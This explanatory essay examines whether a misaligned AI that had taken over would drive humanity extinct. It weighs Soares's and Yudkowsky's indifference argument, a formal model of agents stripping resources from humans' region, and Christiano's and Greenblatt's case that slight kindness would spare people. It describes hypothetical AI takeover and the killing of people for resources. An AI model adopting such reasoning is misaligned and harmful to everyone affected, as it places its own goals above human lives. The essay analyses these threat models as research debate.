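In late December 2025, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good, polled its readers on what they meant by doom. Respondents chose the mildest scenario they would still call doom, on a scale that ran from a catastrophe of suffering, through extinction, a thousand people kept in a space station forever and a bloodless takeover, to a very unequal future. About 80% of the 21 who answered did not count disempowerment as doom. One who did thought a bloodless takeover would be doom even if human welfare rose rapidly, because so much of the long-term future would be lost. Another thought most of the scenarios in the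 middle of the scale were unrealistic, because people who are powerless and in the way simply end up dead.

The pollster also asked how likely mass loss of life would be, and how likely disempowerment without mass loss of life would be, if AGI (AI that is generally about as capable as people) were developed. The median was 15% for each. That resembles Christiano's even split between takeovers that kill most people and takeovers that do not. But twelve people answered one question and at most seven answered the other, mass death is not extinction, and some of the mass deaths might come from war or failed takeovers. The pollster had also told respondents to count gradual disempowerment as extinction if it eventually ended in extinction, which moves some bad futures from disempowerment to mass loss of life.

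The pollster's own answers are more informative because they come from one person, so a ratio can be calculated from them. The pollster gave a 15% chance of mass loss of life and a 60% chance of disempowerment without it. If all of the mass deaths came from successful takeovers, about 20% of takeovers would involve mass death (15 ÷ 75), and extinction would be some part of that 20%.

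## The argument that an indifferent AI would kill everyone

The highest estimates of extinction given takeover rest on an argument about an AI that neither cares about people nor wishes them harm. Soares gave a short version of it in *But why would the AI kill us?*, and he and Yudkowsky defend it in their 2025 book and its online supplement. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about you and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

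Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. A misaligned AI holds effectively all power, so humans cannot stop it from doing what it wants.
2. It gives human survival no weight.
3. More matter, energy and security would help it achieve its aims.
4. Leaving humans alive would cost it some matter, energy or security.
5. So it does not leave humans alive, and everyone dies.

The fourth premise does not require an estimate of how much the AI would save. If the AI gives human survival no weight, even a tiny saving is reason enough to kill people or let them die, as long as the AI gains more than it loses by doing so.

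### How people would die

Soares begins with Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else", and adds that plants and animals are also fuel. He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, but warns that he has not checked the calculation for years. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a similar ratio: a square metre receives about 10 million joules of sunlight per day, and its biomass contains about 100 million joules of chemical energy.

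On those figures, burning the living surface of the Earth would give the AI about as much energy as ten days of sunshine, and it could do so only once. Soares thinks getting that energy early would still be worthwhile, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, and an AI that launches its probes slightly sooner can reach a few more of them. The AI could also kill everyone without burning the biosphere. If it enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures the star's light, Earth would freeze.

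Christiano thinks people are more likely to die from the by-products of rapid industrialisation, which could wreck Earth's climate long before anyone encloses the Sun. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in a page of their supplement, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* They argue that even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would start from Earth, and that its most straightforward way to reach the others would be to extract Earth's resources, leaving the planet uninhabitable. An AI could kill people this way by building enough ordinary mines, factories and power stations with no concern for the air or water. The argument therefore avoids an objection raised by a commenter under Soares's post, that taking people apart for their atoms presupposes extremely efficient nanotechnology, which may be physically impossible.

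Soares also argues that the AI would have a reason to kill people deliberately, because humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks taking people apart would be much easier than monitoring them closely enough to stop every secret project. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about advanced AI for many years, replied that an AI society could assign several superintelligent police to every human, using an amount of energy that is not large compared with what the human's own body uses. Monitoring would then take few resources, but an indifferent AI would still kill people if that took fewer.

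Fear of rivals does not by itself explain literal extinction, however. An AI that killed only to prevent rivals could leave a few thousand foragers alive, since without computers they are not going to build a superintelligence. A ruined climate or a darkened Sun would kill these survivors too unless somebody sheltered them. The AI might also kill people to gain power, but this argument concerns what happens after it has taken over.

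### A formal model of indifference

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument into mathematics. In their model, the world consists of separate regions, and an agent owns a stock of resources that it spends on actions in those regions. Some actions use up resources and others yield more. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region, adds these utilities up, and picks the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to region *i* if its utility there is the same whatever happens:

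U_i(s) = U_i(s′) for all possible states s and s′ of region *i*

Suppose humans live in such a region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan that returns any resources it borrows and produces extra, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. They prove that if the humans' region offers a cheap lunch, and the extra resources would let the agent do any better elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes resources from the humans' region.

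They extend this to an agent that cares slightly. Let Δu be the most that the state of the humans' region could matter to the agent, u the best total it can reach elsewhere without that region's resources, and u* a total it can reach elsewhere with them. It will still take resources from the region if:

u* > u + Δu

With u = 100 and Δu = 1, the theorem guarantees that the agent will take the resources if they would raise its total elsewhere to 102, but not if they would raise it only to 100.5.

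These theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something from the humans' region, not that it takes everything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a stronger result in a toy world called the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to the humans' region, and there are at least as many 0s elsewhere as there are bits in that region, it burns every bit there or all but one. If it does care about the region, it still burns nearly all the 0s there or turns them into 1s, whatever arrangement the inhabitants would have preferred.

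Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system can calculate a perfect plan, and that the agent in their model stands outside the world it acts on. They also say the model does not show that powerful AI must be dangerous, because it covers only agents that try to maximise some quantity. The proofs help to show that the conclusion follows from the premises for such agents, but they are not evidence about what a real AI would want.

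### Objections that grant the indifference

Some objections are meant to work even if the AI cares nothing for us. One is that far more energy is available elsewhere than on Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute to the physicist Frank Tipler the view that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They reply that the AI can mine the asteroids and also strip the Earth, as long as stripping the Earth yields more resources than it uses.

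Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the point that resources are abundant by comparing how AI would treat humans with how people treat chimpanzees. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although many people try to protect them and hardly anyone wants them dead. People already have plenty of land, but they also want the land and wood where chimpanzees live. This reply works if the AI is indifferent to humans. Abundant resources mean the AI would give up little by sparing them, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to give up even that.

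Another objection is that people have not killed all the cows. Soares answers that we keep cows because we cannot yet turn their matter into anything more useful to us. If laboratories learn to grow meat well, the number of cows may collapse, as the number of horses did after cars arrived. According to a student's summary on a Bucknell University course site, the 2025 book also uses the example of horses: people took good care of them while they needed them for transport, and stopped needing them when better machines arrived.

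There are still many horses, which Soares attributes to some people liking them, and humans would be safe in the same way with an AI that liked having them around. But such an AI would violate the second premise, so the surviving horses do not help an objector who has granted it. They do not support Soares much either, because no human society has been wholly indifferent to animals. The history of cows, horses and chimpanzees can only show what happens when a powerful species cares somewhat about others.

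The AI might instead find people interesting to study. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that valued fascination would probably have better sources of it than humans.

#### Trade

The trade objection relies on the economic principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Suppose that an AI can make either 1,000 computer chips or 100 loaves of bread in an hour, and a person can make one chip or one loaf. To make a loaf, the AI gives up ten chips, while the person gives up only one. If the AI buys loaves from the person at five chips each, both gain. In an eight-hour day, the person can make eight loaves, and the AI gains 40 chips by buying them instead of making them itself.

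Now suppose the AI could take the land and energy that keep the person alive and use them to run machines that make an extra 1,000 chips a day. It would gain far more by taking them than by trading. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the general point that the theory predicts mutual benefit only under certain conditions, which probably fail if one side can force the other to work or seize its resources.

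*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of a person who can make a hundred cat videos a day. Even if the universe lasted only one more day, the AI would try to seize that person's resources if it had a one in fifty thousand chance of succeeding, and with a longer future it would accept worse odds. Comparative advantage would lead the AI to trade with people who were already protected from seizure, but it would not protect them.

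Soares makes the same argument, saying that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that works without payment. An early period of profitable work alongside AI would not refute this argument. A paper hosted by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, follows people and horses over about 6,000 years. Technological progress first raised the number of horses, but the number later collapsed. The paper concludes that neither trade nor competition between superintelligences is likely to protect humans.

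Some readers of Soares's post thought a single all-powerful AI unlikely, and that if there were many, perhaps some would make deals with us. One commenter answered that several AIs could agree to divide up the universe and leave humans out. Another pointed out that the European colonial powers fought one another constantly while they conquered everybody else. The objectors replied that cooperation is hard for AIs too, and that humans might have AI tools of their own. If those tools gave people real bargaining power, the first premise would be false and the scenario would not be a takeover in the sense used in this debate.

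#### An AI with modest aims

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many goals would want to expand even if only one of them could never be fully satisfied. Your desire for oxygen is satisfied once you can breathe, but your desire to improve the world may never be, so you would always want more. An AI with a simple goal could also keep using resources to make itself surer of success. If it only wanted a certain car to be red, it could keep checking the colour and building defences against anybody who might repaint it.

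A lazy AI, one that stops when the result is good enough, would not necessarily be safer. *Can we just make it lazy?* argues that such an AI might find it just as easy to build a harder-working AI to do the job.

These replies are weaker than the ones about energy and trade because they depend on the AI pursuing its leftover goals as far as it can. An AI might instead follow habits or complete tasks without trying to maximise anything. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that could be satisfied would begin on Earth and might not protect people if it did not care about them. But that argument makes extinction likely only if the AI's aims require enough industry to ruin the planet.

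### The premise in dispute

Christiano, Shulman and Greenblatt all give lower chances of extinction than Yudkowsky and Soares, but they largely accept that an all-powerful AI with no reason to spare people would let them die. Christiano complained that Soares had skipped the important question. He thought the AI would gain so little from killing humans, perhaps a billionth of its resources or less, that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more. He thought an AI might kill us for resources out of pure indifference, but that other causes of mass death were more likely. Greenblatt was puzzled that Soares insisted on "such a specific technical point".

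Shulman agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment, but qualified the second premise. An AI might not care about people for their own sake and still keep them alive for trade or scientific study, or because it was unsure how other powerful beings would react if it killed them. The premise therefore has to mean that the AI has no reason at all to keep people alive. The argument is then close to a truism, and the probability of extinction depends mostly on how likely the premise is to be true. Christiano could see someone putting the chance that an AI would care a little as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%. The reader of Greenblatt's notes who put it at no more than 10 to 15% was close to the figure Christiano ruled out.

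Soares agrees that the second premise needs a separate defence. After this exchange he added a sentence to the top of his post clarifying that it was about an AI truly indifferent to humans and other sentient life. He acknowledged, "for the third time, with some exasperation", that this argument alone did not show that we will probably all die, and that the post did not argue for the missing piece.

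It does give his reason. He thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem, if the concern has to last as the AI becomes extremely capable and reflects on its own values. He refers readers to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal. He also refers them to the fragility of value, the idea that leaving out one part of what people care about can ruin the result. The orthogonality thesis shows at most that a brilliant AI could be indifferent to us, not how likely that is.

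In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that giving an AI a tiny amount of concern for people would be almost as hard as giving it a large amount. Developers who could make an AI care about actual people, in a way those people would welcome, would already have solved most of the problem, and could easily increase the share of resources the AI spent on them. Giving an AI some human-like values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight. For example, an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this to happen, since anyone able to get that close could probably fix the last defect before releasing the AI.

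Christiano answers that an AI could come to care slightly about humans without anybody engineering it. Preferences form in messy ways, which is part of what makes alignment hard, and there are many ways for a mind to end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it. This is a good reply, because the difficulty of producing a trait on purpose is weak evidence of how often it appears by accident. For instance, some chatbots flatter their users, though their developers did not set out to make them do so.

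Soares thinks the helpfulness of today's AIs is weak evidence of real concern. On Clearer Thinking he compared AI training with human evolution. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well, but it later led people to invent Oreos. An observer could not have told whether those ancestors wanted health or sweetness, because they would have eaten the same food either way. Similarly, an AI that cares about users and an AI with strange drives that overlap with helpfulness would both behave well in training. Soares therefore looks at cases where the two explanations predict different behavior, such as chatbots that encourage users' psychotic delusions even though they say, when asked, that this is wrong.

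If the theory that AIs are indifferent to people and the theory that they have some concern for people predict helpfulness equally well, then observing helpfulness is not evidence for either. The psychosis cases suggest that AIs have drives nobody intended, but those drives could include some slight concern for people. Evolution, for example, left humans with a taste for Oreos and also with a concern for animals that leads some people to set up sanctuaries.

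The supplement therefore also considers an AI that does care. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine one that has absorbed millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, including one for "free people getting what they want", and that devotes a billionth of the universe to it. They doubt that AIs would pick up preferences so readily, and suspect that doing so is a human quirk. Even if AIs did, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the other preferences to distort this one. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove its most painful parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit humans too.

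The phrase "free people getting what they want" also has many possible meanings. The AI might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It might count all animals nearly equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous kind. It might isolate people from one another to stop them killing each other, enforce the values of the 2020s forever, or build a small world that satisfies people's cruelty along with their kindness. It might steer human development towards its own strange tastes, or scan everyone's brain and run the copies in a simulation.

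Yudkowsky and Soares present these as examples, not predictions, and they argue well that slight concern would seldom produce a wonderful future. But they are less persuasive about extinction, because humans survive in the examples of isolation, frozen values and satisfied cruelty. Everyone clearly dies only in the example of the fatal wish, although the nematode paradise might leave no room for us. Whether the outcomes with simulated or reshaped humans count as extinction depends on the definitions of death discussed earlier.

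Soares's reply to Christiano also argues for a ruined future without establishing that humans would go extinct. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he counts distorted versions of humanity as a form of death. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, he and Yudkowsky say that their book's title does not express complete certainty, but they still call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

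## Whether slight concern for humans would be enough to spare them

Feeding and warming eight billion people would take almost none of a spacefaring AI's resources. Yudkowsky makes this calculation in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), although the essay argues against expecting mercy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so humanity needs about 800 gigawatts, a few millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Even if crops turned only a hundredth of that light into food, people could live on less than a thousandth of it. An AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors could also leave a gap to keep Earth in daylight. Earth fills about one part in 2.2 billion of the sky as seen from the Sun, so the AI would lose only that share of the Sun's energy.

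### The price of delay

An AI that wants as much of the universe as it can get would mainly lose time by sparing people. To keep them alive while its industry grew, it would have to slow down and shelter them, or move the most damaging work into space. During that delay, some galaxies would move permanently out of its reach.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts this loss at about one part in five billion for each year of delay. He estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that about 20 billion galaxies, holding at least 10²¹ stars, are still within reach. A month is a twelfth of a year, so a month's delay costs one part in 60 billion:

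20 billion galaxies ÷ 60 billion ≈ 1/3 of a galaxy

That is about 17 billion stars. The table does the same sum for other delays.

| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost | Galaxies lost | Stars lost | Who has suggested a delay of about this length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 0.01 | 550 million | Christiano, if MIRI is right about how fast an AI could industrialise |
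| One month | 1 in 60 billion | 1/3 | 17 billion | Christiano, for keeping Earth livable; Greenblatt, as the likely maximum for moving people into shelters |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion | 4 | 200 billion | Greenblatt, as the likely maximum for leaving Earth intact |
| Three years | 1 in 1.7 billion | 12 | 600 billion | Greenblatt, as the outer limit for leaving Earth intact |

In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimated that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. At Ord's rate, a billionth corresponds to a delay of five years and a trillionth to about two days, so Christiano's month falls well inside his own range.

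In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt compares how much of the AI's resources different ways of sparing people would take. Keeping them only as uploads might take a trillionth or less. Keeping their bodies alive in shelters would take more, and leaving Earth intact would take even more, though probably less than a billionth.

A commenter thought Greenblatt was underrating the AI's early choice between starting its Dyson sphere at once with material from Earth and sparing the planet by starting with the Moon and then Mercury, where delays are harder to avoid. Greenblatt answered that the AI could build at full speed on Earth until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume building. He expected the pause to last less than a month, at least if takeoff was fast.

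Giving people a star later would add almost nothing to what the AI would lose by sparing them, since a month's delay would lose it about 17 billion times as much.

One part in 60 billion is a tiny share, but it still amounts to 17 billion stars. Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought it a fallacy to infer that an AI that cares slightly about humans would spend a slight percentage of its resources on them, because even if preserving Earth takes only a billionth of the reachable galaxies, the AI could do a great deal with that billionth.

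A third commenter made the point in terms of computing power. A kilogram of matter might support at least 10³⁵ operations a second, and a person living in minimal comfort might require 8,000 kilograms of matter, a hundred times their own weight. Keeping one person alive for one second would mean the AI gave up nearly 10³⁹ operations, about as many as all of today's computers could perform in three billion years. The commenter concluded that no AI would keep people in biological form.

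Someone replied that the same reasoning seemed to apply to their own values, and that on reflection they too ought to prefer a universe without biological humans. They found this heretical but were not convinced it was wrong. Most people would draw the opposite lesson, because they know that other people's bodies use matter that could do something else and don't regard that as a reason to kill anyone. The large numbers are decisive only for an AI that compares every star and every kilogram with its best alternative use.

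### Whether a misaligned AI would care slightly

Christiano uses "kindness", for want of a better word, to mean caring a little that existing creatures get what they themselves want, even if they are too weak to insist on it. Liking something about a creature is not enough, because somebody who likes the look of cows might breed prettier cows, which would do nothing for the cows alive now.

Humans have some concern for others. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, and a trillionth of that is $100. Humanity spends far more than $100 a year on protecting the environment and helping strangers, and Christiano thinks people would spend more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks we would collectively devote much more than a millionth of our resources to the wishes of whatever weak creatures existed.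 If so, to be confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to us, we would have to expect it to be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species we know.

He adds that an AI with messy values, meaning many loosely related preferences, is more likely to have a kind one among them. Training is also unlikely to remove such a small preference, because it would rarely affect what the AI did.

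#### Generalising from one species

The argument's obvious weakness is that humans are a single example. A critic might suspect Christiano of picking kindness because humans happen to have it, since any species could assume that other minds share its quirks. Christiano replies that this would be a fair complaint if he had argued that AIs will like art because humans do. But any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI will be kind to it, so humans did not choose the question because of how they turned out.

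This answers the charge of bias, but the sample is still a single species. That species' kindness is a reason to think kindness isn't astronomically rare among minds produced by evolution. It is less clear how far this applies to minds produced by training.

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that human niceness carries over badly to AI. Evolution selected for reproduction, and niceness arose only because it happened to help, so it could probably have arisen in many ways and taken many forms. Human niceness is detailed, and a mind that differed in those details could end up far from anything people would recognise as nice.

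Yudkowsky has listed about ten contingent facts about our ancestors that may explain human kindness. For example, they had to trade favours, they weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship, and they used empathy to predict one another. Christiano understands him to conclude that aliens have a small chance of being nice and AIs trained by current methods have almost none. Christiano instead argues that if ten unrelated facts each made humans somewhat kinder, kindness has many possible causes, and other minds will probably have some of their own.

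Christiano names several influences that could make AI kind to people. Its developers train it in an environment that rewards kindness to people, they train it to imitate people who are known to be kind, and everyone who deals with it expects it to seem kind. He thinks these influences are, if anything, stronger than the ones that acted on our ancestors. He found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were not very intelligent, and might have removed their kindness if it had continued as they became more intelligent, whereas developers will keep training AIs as they become more intelligent. He thinks this would remove kindness only if being kind put an AI at a disadvantage in training.

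#### What human data might teach an AI

A participant in a 2024 LessWrong discussion argued that a language model learns from human writing, so before further training it imitates people with about the range of kindness found on the internet and in books. Further training to be helpful and harmless seems to make it kinder, while training it to reach other goals by trial and error might make it less kind.

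Another participant replied that a chatbot's kind words are poor evidence of kind preferences, because the process that produces them need not resemble what goes on in a kind person. Soares raised the same doubt by comparing AI training with evolution, and the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that acting nicely 95% of the time does not make an AI 95% nice.

Human attitudes toward others range from kindness to cruelty. One participant pointed out that people have disagreed widely about who deserves concern, and that an AI able to imitate anybody could imitate the worst of them. Christiano had written that people wouldn't kill cows for arbitrarily insignificant reasons, and a critic answered that factory farming slaughters billions of animals a year. Someone defended Christiano by arguing that most people would stop paying for slaughter if they could get equally good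 steak without it for the same price.

That defence is probably right, but it also shows that slight concern does little when sparing others takes more than a slight sacrifice. People have some concern for cows, but they kill them in vast numbers because they value meat more. Christiano's argument therefore depends heavily on estimates of how much an AI would lose by delaying.

Whether a misaligned AI would spare humans may depend more on how it became misaligned than on anything about human nature. Several participants in the 2024 discussion thought that an AI whose training had taught it a distorted version of its developers' aims would probably keep some concern for people, but that an AI that had only pretended to share those aims, and whose real goals were unrelated to them, would probably have none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect unrelated goals. Nobody in the discussion offered a way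 to tell in advance which kind of misalignment would occur.

#### Whether respect for people is a narrow target

Greenblatt proposed that an AI might respect the actual preferences of existing intelligent beings. A commenter objected, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that anyone with a decent chance of hitting such a narrow target would already have solved most of the alignment problem. Greenblatt replied that humans give some weight to respecting such preferences. He thought an AI was reasonably likely to pick up a small preference for doing so even if its developers did only the alignment work needed to sell it.

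Soares doubts that people themselves have this kind of kindness. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that also led the fish to grow wiser and learn the meaning of friendship, he would choose that instead. If humans met a young alien civilisation, he expects they would want to teach it about friendship more than to grant its wishes. An AI would probably have equally strong opinions about how those it helped should develop.

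He also thinks satisfying a weaker creature's preferences is harder than it sounds. A baby's preferences don't settle whether it should grow up. Teenagers hold foolish philosophies and might permanently commit to one if they could. An AI could satisfy people's wishes one at a time, with their agreement at every step, and still leave them in a condition they would have rejected at the start.

Christiano thinks ordinary kindness is more robust than this. If you try to help people and they hate your plan, you try something else. He allows that some utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good they produce, might "help" people in a way most people consider as bad as murder, but he regards this as an unusual feature of utilitarians. He thinks an AI willing to spend a trillionth of its resources on kindness might only store people's brains and run them later, but he doesn't think anyone would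 have to die if it were willing to spend a billionth.

The people in Soares's examples are still alive, as they are in several of the supplement's, so Christiano has the stronger argument on extinction. Soares partly accepted this. By the end of the exchange he was leaning somewhat towards the view that an AI with arbitrary drives would keep existing humans and warp them in a direction it preferred, though he thought the argument supported a chance of only "at least 1 in 1000". He hadn't tried to work out how confident he was that people would simply end up dead, and wasn't sure the figure would exceed 90%.

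#### Whether kindness would last

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, accepts that an AI at about human level might have something like human kindness. He doesn't expect that kindness to last as the AI grows more intelligent and reflects on what it cares about. People once cared about the gods in the sky and the spirits that made their crops grow. Many stopped because they learned that these didn't exist, without feeling they had given up any of their values. Habryka thinks "agent", "preference" and "existing" may turn out to be similarly confused ideas.

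He isn't sure that his own kindness would survive this process. He thinks he might conclude, after long reflection, that beings who happened to be alive in 2022 deserve no more consideration than beings who could exist instead. An AI might similarly transfer its concern to an idealised human that it found more rewarding to be kind to.

Another participant compared the process to growing up. If three-year-olds were building an AI, they might ask whether it would be kind to stuffed animals, and the sensible answer would be no, since even adults who are fond of a teddy bear don't want laws to protect it. A more mature mind might likewise outgrow concern for kittens or people. The comparison works if the AI discovers that people lack something it thought they had. Adults stop worrying about stuffed animals because they learn that stuffed animals feel nothing, and an AI won't learn that about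 people.

Christiano and Greenblatt both found it implausible that people would reason their way out of kindness to existing creatures. Greenblatt thought he might choose to end his own existence to free resources for something better, but would probably still keep alive those who wanted to live. Christiano didn't believe that people would lose even 99% of their kindness through reflection. If they did, kindness of one part in a million would shrink to one part in a hundred million, which is still ten times the billionth that Greenblatt thinks would be enough to keep Earth intact.

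Selection could also remove AIs' concern for people. AIs will build other AIs, and those that are best at seizing resources will multiply. One participant therefore feared that a tiny concern for people would disappear over many generations unless AIs learned early on to coordinate. Greenblatt replied that an AI can care a little about people and still do whatever is needed to keep its power, so selection would do little to remove that concern. He made an exception for all-out races between AIs, in which sparing people could put an AI at a disadvantage.

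### A share of wealth or a weight against alternatives

The commenter who complained about losing galaxies used an example to argue that an AI that cared slightly about humans might still let everyone die. Somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 just eats peaches, rather than buying apples 1% of the time or giving them 1% of the pantry. An AI that valued galaxies full of something else more than a living Earth would likewise take the galaxies every time, unless it had a special taste for variety.

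Two quite different things can therefore go by the name of slight concern. Let *d* be the share of all reachable resources that the AI loses by sparing people. An AI might set aside a fixed share *f* of whatever it owns for keeping them alive, in which case it spares them if:

f > d

Or it might give human survival a fixed value *H* and compare that with what it could otherwise do. If there are *N* stars within reach and each is worth *v* to the AI, it spares people only if:

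H > v × d × N

A universe with more stars gives an AI less reason to spare people if it weighs their survival against its other goals, but makes no difference to an AI that sets aside a fixed share of its resources for them.

A reader on the Redwood Research site showed how large the difference is by imagining an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills, gains 10 from letting humans have a star, and gains 1,000 from using a star itself. Killing everyone would lose this AI 8 billion units, far more than the Solar System is worth to it, so the reader supposed that it would slow its expansion to avoid killing people.

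On Ord's figures, this AI would wait only about 20 minutes to spare humans, because it values 8 billion human lives as much as 8 million stars and would lose 200 billion stars for each year of delay. It would wait a month only if it valued each human life at more than two stars. An AI that set aside a fixed billionth of its resources for humans would wait up to five years.

Greenblatt replied to the peach example that by slight caring he means being willing to give up a fixed share of one's resources, something like a billionth or a trillionth, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He would call the fruit buyer's attitude a slight preference, and he agreed that the vastness of the reachable galaxies could outweigh it. He also agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep people alive, since it would see them only as using some of that matter.

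He thinks fixed-share concern is common among people. Even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or kill aliens for their planet when they would give up so little by leaving them alone. A commenter suggested that this may be a quirk of human minds that a typical AI trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for success) would not share. Another thought it absurd to expect a superintelligence to be as insensitive to scale as we are, because a mind that ignored large differences in size would be bad at many tasks.

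That objection is strong if the AI has to ignore scale everywhere, but much weaker if the AI only has a rule against killing those who are already there, because that rule would not make the rest of its planning any worse. One participant in the 2024 discussion pointed out that a mind can have preferences about how it behaves as well as about outcomes, and that a preference for not treating others terribly in return for minuscule gains need not make it much less competitive.

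Human respect for others is conditional, though. A commenter asked Greenblatt to imagine a planet of conscious beings whose conventional morality told them to build a superintelligence that would turn everyone, including their children, into paperclips. Many people would want to stop these aliens by force, whatever their wishes. An AI that generally respected people's wishes might find something in human life just as intolerable.

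Christiano's point about messy values is little help in predicting what form an AI's concern for humans would take. A mind with many preferences probably has a kind one among them, but that preference protects people only if it has something like its own share of the mind's resources. A mind that divided its resources among its preferences, like a parliament in which every faction controls some of the money, would use a little to satisfy the kind one, but a mind that added up all its preferences and took the highest-scoring option might never act on it. One commenter thought that today's language models have several motivations, including kindness, but still gave roughly even odds that AIs built from them would end up maximising whichever motivation was strongest.

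### Impatience, neglect and competing concerns

An AI with concern of the fixed-share kind could still let people die if it would lose more from delay than Ord's figures imply. The cosmic loss from waiting a month is one part in 60 billion only for an AI that values a galaxy in the distant future as much as one now. If the AI instead valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 1,200, which is 50 million times as much, and a slight concern for humans would not outweigh that loss.

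Greenblatt puts the threshold for danger far lower than this, at an AI that would lose much more than one part in a million of the value from a month's delay. He takes comfort that an impatient AI also has less to gain from taking over, especially if much of the value will have faded by the time it succeeds, and more reason to accept a deal with humans beforehand.

Both effects are weak if the impatience is mild. An AI that discounts by 1% a year and needs five years to take over loses only about 5% of the prize by waiting, which will hardly deter it. To spare people afterwards, it would still have to give up 50 million times more value than a perfectly patient AI would. Once a takeover has happened, mild impatience may therefore be more dangerous to people than extreme impatience. The same applies to an AI that isn't impatient but prefers resources near Earth, because it would also find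 the early period unusually valuable.

The AI might also neglect people. Human organisations almost never do well at pursuing tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work, because somebody has to notice them, plan for them and see them through. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion would be better able to pursue such priorities. He considers it plausible but unlikely that an AI would have a slight desire to save people, know that it did, and never act on it.

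A participant in the 2024 discussion thought an AI with slight concern for humans would probably neglect them. Taking people into account complicates every plan that affects them, and the participant suspected that even working out how much sunlight to spare would take an AI more effort than the sunlight was worth to it. But an AI that had moved everyone into shelters could mostly ignore them afterwards. It would need to plan around people while it was still building on Earth, when it would have the least computing power to spare.

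The commenter who wrote about peaches gave another reason why an AI might sincerely say it would rather save people and still fail to do so. A model might choose somewhat at random, picking an option more often the more it values that option. It would sometimes preserve Earth if that took a single choice. But if preserving Earth takes a long series of steps, and at each step the model can switch to something it values more, it will almost never finish. With a 10% chance of persisting at each of five steps, it would succeed on average once in 100,000 attempts.

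People would also have to compete with everything else that the AI cared about slightly. In his essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky calculates that asking a superintelligence to spare Earth's sunlight is like asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman worth $170 billion, for $77. Even if Arnault gave away his whole fortune in $77 gifts to random causes, he could fund only about two billion of them. There are vastly more possible causes than that, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

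Yudkowsky's Arnault analogy is a good reason not to expect help from an AI that has no particular interest in us. It is weaker if the AI cares about us even slightly, because an AI that spent a billionth of its wealth on each of its concerns could fund a billion of them. Yudkowsky himself says that Arnault could spend the $77 "if he wanted to", and that the analogy depends almost entirely on this condition. He was arguing against the claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone merely because the Solar System is large.

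A commenter on Greenblatt's notes raised a harder version of the objection. Sparing people would delay the AI's entire expansion, and the AI can't choose to accept only a fraction of that delay. If it gave a trillionth of its resources to each of a very large number of causes, people's share would fall well short of the one part in 60 billion that it would lose to a month's delay. A partial contribution might save nobody, because the shelters would have to be finished in time.

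If the AI also cared about whales and chimpanzees, saving everyone it cared about would take more resources, since it would have to preserve their habitats. Greenblatt accepted this point, although he thought it natural for an AI to care more about human preferences. He estimated that the AI would then have to keep the Earth intact, which would probably still take less than a billionth of its resources, and that it would have more reason to do so.

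### Motives that would harm people

Christiano pointed out to Soares that because sparing people would take so few of an AI's resources, slight motives against them could matter as much as slight motives for them. For example, an AI might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or it might not like humans very much.

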